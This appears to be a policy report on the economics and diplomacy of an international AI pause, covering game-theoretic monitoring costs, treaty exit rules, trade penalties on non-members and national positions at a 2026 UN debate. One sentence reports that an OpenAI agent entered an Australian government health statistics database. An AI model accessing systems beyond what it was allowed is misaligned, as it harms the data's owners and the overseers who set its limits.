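A country might benefit from joining a pause at first but not later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses game theory to examine this problem for a leading country and a follower. Each must be able to detect a secret advance by the other and respond before that advance becomes decisive. Companies keep adding compute during the pause, so a country that cheats could advance faster after two years than on the first day. The other country then has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring. Once the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating, the agreement stops being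 worthwhile.

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and compute doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. By the end of the second year, it would need only 5.7 months. Cooperation is worthwhile as long as this catch-up time stays above 6.9 months, which it does until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries do matched safety research that each can verify, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

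These dates depend on invented payoffs and an assumed path for AI progress, so month 18.9 is not a reliable date for planning. The mechanism seems sound, though. A cap on chip production would slow the growth in compute and help the United States and China keep their agreement for longer, but it would hurt Taiwan and South Korea more than any other part of a pause.

Finke compares eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment, and addresses the same problem through exit rules. Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. To raise it, members would have to agree on conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and wider social damage. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

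The paper does not model a country whose costs rise over time, but its rules would strongly affect such a country. Suppose a pause is worth 5 percent of income a year to a member and costs it 3 percent in the first year, rising by one point a year to 7 percent in the fifth. Over five years, costs and benefits both total 25 percent of a year's income, so the country might well sign. After three years, however, it has a net gain of 3 percent and expects a net loss of 3 percent over the remaining two. If its departure would end the treaty, its best choice is then to leave. To keep it in, the other members would have to offer it more than 3 percent of a year's income or threaten a penalty of that size.

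A chip exporter losing sales would have little legal ground for leaving early. The rule on fundamental changes of circumstances applies only if nobody foresaw the change and it radically transforms what the country still has to do. Falling chip sales would be foreseeable and would not change the obligations. The country could call its losses an extraordinary event and leave with four months' notice, but Finke rates such clauses poorly for verifiability, and governments have often disagreed about such claims. It could also wait until the end of year five, when it would have its best chance to demand money or looser limits because an extension needs members' agreement.

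Finke warns that members are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. Yet Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty could build frontier AI. If every country able to build it joined, the main outside threat would be gone, but unhappy members would have fewer legal ways to leave.

The costs of a pause would probably grow over time for countries that use AI rather than for those that make chips. Chip sales fall most steeply in the first year, and workers and factories can gradually move to other products. The loss from not having better models starts small and accumulates, as in the earlier US example. Chip exporters would need most of their help early, while the United States, Europe and India would care more about review dates.

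### Restricting trade with outsiders

Members could also make it expensive for other countries to stay out. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes one of the best-known schemes. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, after checking that they enforce common safety standards. Members would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods or their supply chains involved AI. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries. Certification could require countries to apply both bans, so each new member would make staying out more expensive.

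The scheme borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks are more cautious about doing business with those countries. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that being put on the FATF's "gray list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The UAE spent two years on the list and tightened its rules to get off it. Wagman, a former chair of the FATF's risk group, wants an AI pact to make cheating so easy to detect and so costly that rivals comply without trusting each other.

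The main objection to an import ban is that it could divide the world economy. Companies now use AI in so many ways that the ban could cover almost any product. If a clothing factory plans its deliveries with a chatbot, its shirts arguably have AI in their supply chain. If China were not certified, it would face barriers on most of its exports and have a strong incentive to build a rival system with its own members. IMF staff estimated in 2023 that severe trade fragmentation could cost up to 7 percent of world output, far more than the 0.4 percent in the IMF's AI downturn scenario.

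The United States is already organizing countries around AI for the opposite purpose. In June, at a summit of its Pax Silica supply-chain partnership, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A certification system would need either US support or enough members to withstand US opposition.

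Narrower restrictions would do less damage. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for states that don't join. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants governments to exclude individual AI companies that fail basic safety requirements. That would spare a country's other exports, but it wouldn't affect a military laboratory that sells nothing abroad.

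Any of these penalties could help bring the UAE or India into an existing pause, but they could hardly force the United States or China to start one, because the other members depend too heavily on those two countries.

### What leaders said at the UN

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Few leaders discussed superintelligence in the strict sense. Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that President Trump used "super intelligence" for all AI, and that speakers after him went back to "artificial intelligence".

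Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (China Daily, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Less than an hour earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing".

The Security Council took up the subject the next day. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the AI executives' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". Xinhua reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for more international cooperation and equal weight for development and safety, while Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on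 its own controls. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as open to international oversight within the UN.

The next table compares these positions with economic exposure. The losses are the earlier estimates for a strict halt, except for the US figure, which is the estimated loss if the whole boom ends.

| | Position at the UN | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejected global governance and a pause | About 0.6% of GDP a year, plus large losses in share prices |
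| China | Wanted cooperation on both development and safety | Up to 0.5% of GDP a year in hardware income |
| South Korea | President Lee Jae Myung warned that AI's benefits could be uneven and offered to host a global AI hub | About 5% of GDP a year |
| France | President Macron wanted the capacity to audit models, but said France would take part in the race | Small |
| Britain | Wanted a single set of global safety standards through the G20 | Small |
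| Brazil | President Lula criticized "a race with no ethical boundaries" and called for regulation | Probably small |
| UAE | Signed the call for mandatory testing | A paper gain on Anthropic shares worth 4% of GDP, plus other AI assets |

South Korea, the most exposed country here, said little about limits, which fits the idea that a country's exposure predicts its position. The UAE does not fit, because it signed an appeal for controls on companies it partly owns. The United States and China do not fit either, because they took opposite positions even though they would lose similar shares of GDP.

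### Exposure, alliances or beliefs?

Exposure to the costs of a pause poorly explains which countries signed the September call, judging by a rough test using the launch list published by the President of the Republic of Finland. None of the four largest net exporters of AI hardware is on the list, although Taiwan is not a UN member and may never have received an invitation. But Norway helped lead the effort despite its large holdings of AI shares, and most countries with little at stake did not sign.

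Alliances explain more of the list, but surprisingly, the United States' NATO allies were more likely to sign than other countries. Eleven of the 31 signed, or 35 percent, compared with nine of the other 161 UN members, or 6 percent. These allies weren't following Washington's lead, since it had already rejected global AI governance in June. Norway and Finland probably approached governments they knew well. Dependence on Washington may still have kept some countries from signing, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea.

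Beliefs about risk seem to best explain leaders' positions on AI controls. Trump opposed controls and compared warnings about AI to what he considers failed predictions about climate change. Xi Jinping was more measured at the Washington summit that week, saying that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Australia signed the call and disclosed two days later that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database, the Center on International Cooperation reports. The comparison is cleaner within American politics, where Trump and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, represent the same country, with the same exposure and allies, but Jeffries wanted action to slow AI development.

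Stated beliefs are an imperfect measure, because a leader who opposes limits has a reason to play down the danger. The evidence also concerns mandatory testing, which would barely reduce a chip maker's orders. No government at the UN asked for a pause, so economic exposure could matter much more once a treaty threatened income.

A government would then have to believe in the danger from AI strongly enough to give up that income. Finke compares AI with nuclear weapons in the 1960s, when President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Borenstein reports that the UN's scientific panel warned in September of a slight but real potential for catastrophic harm from AI. A government that accepts the panel's judgment has good reason to demand testing, but South Korea would need a much stronger reason to give up 5 percent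 of its GDP.
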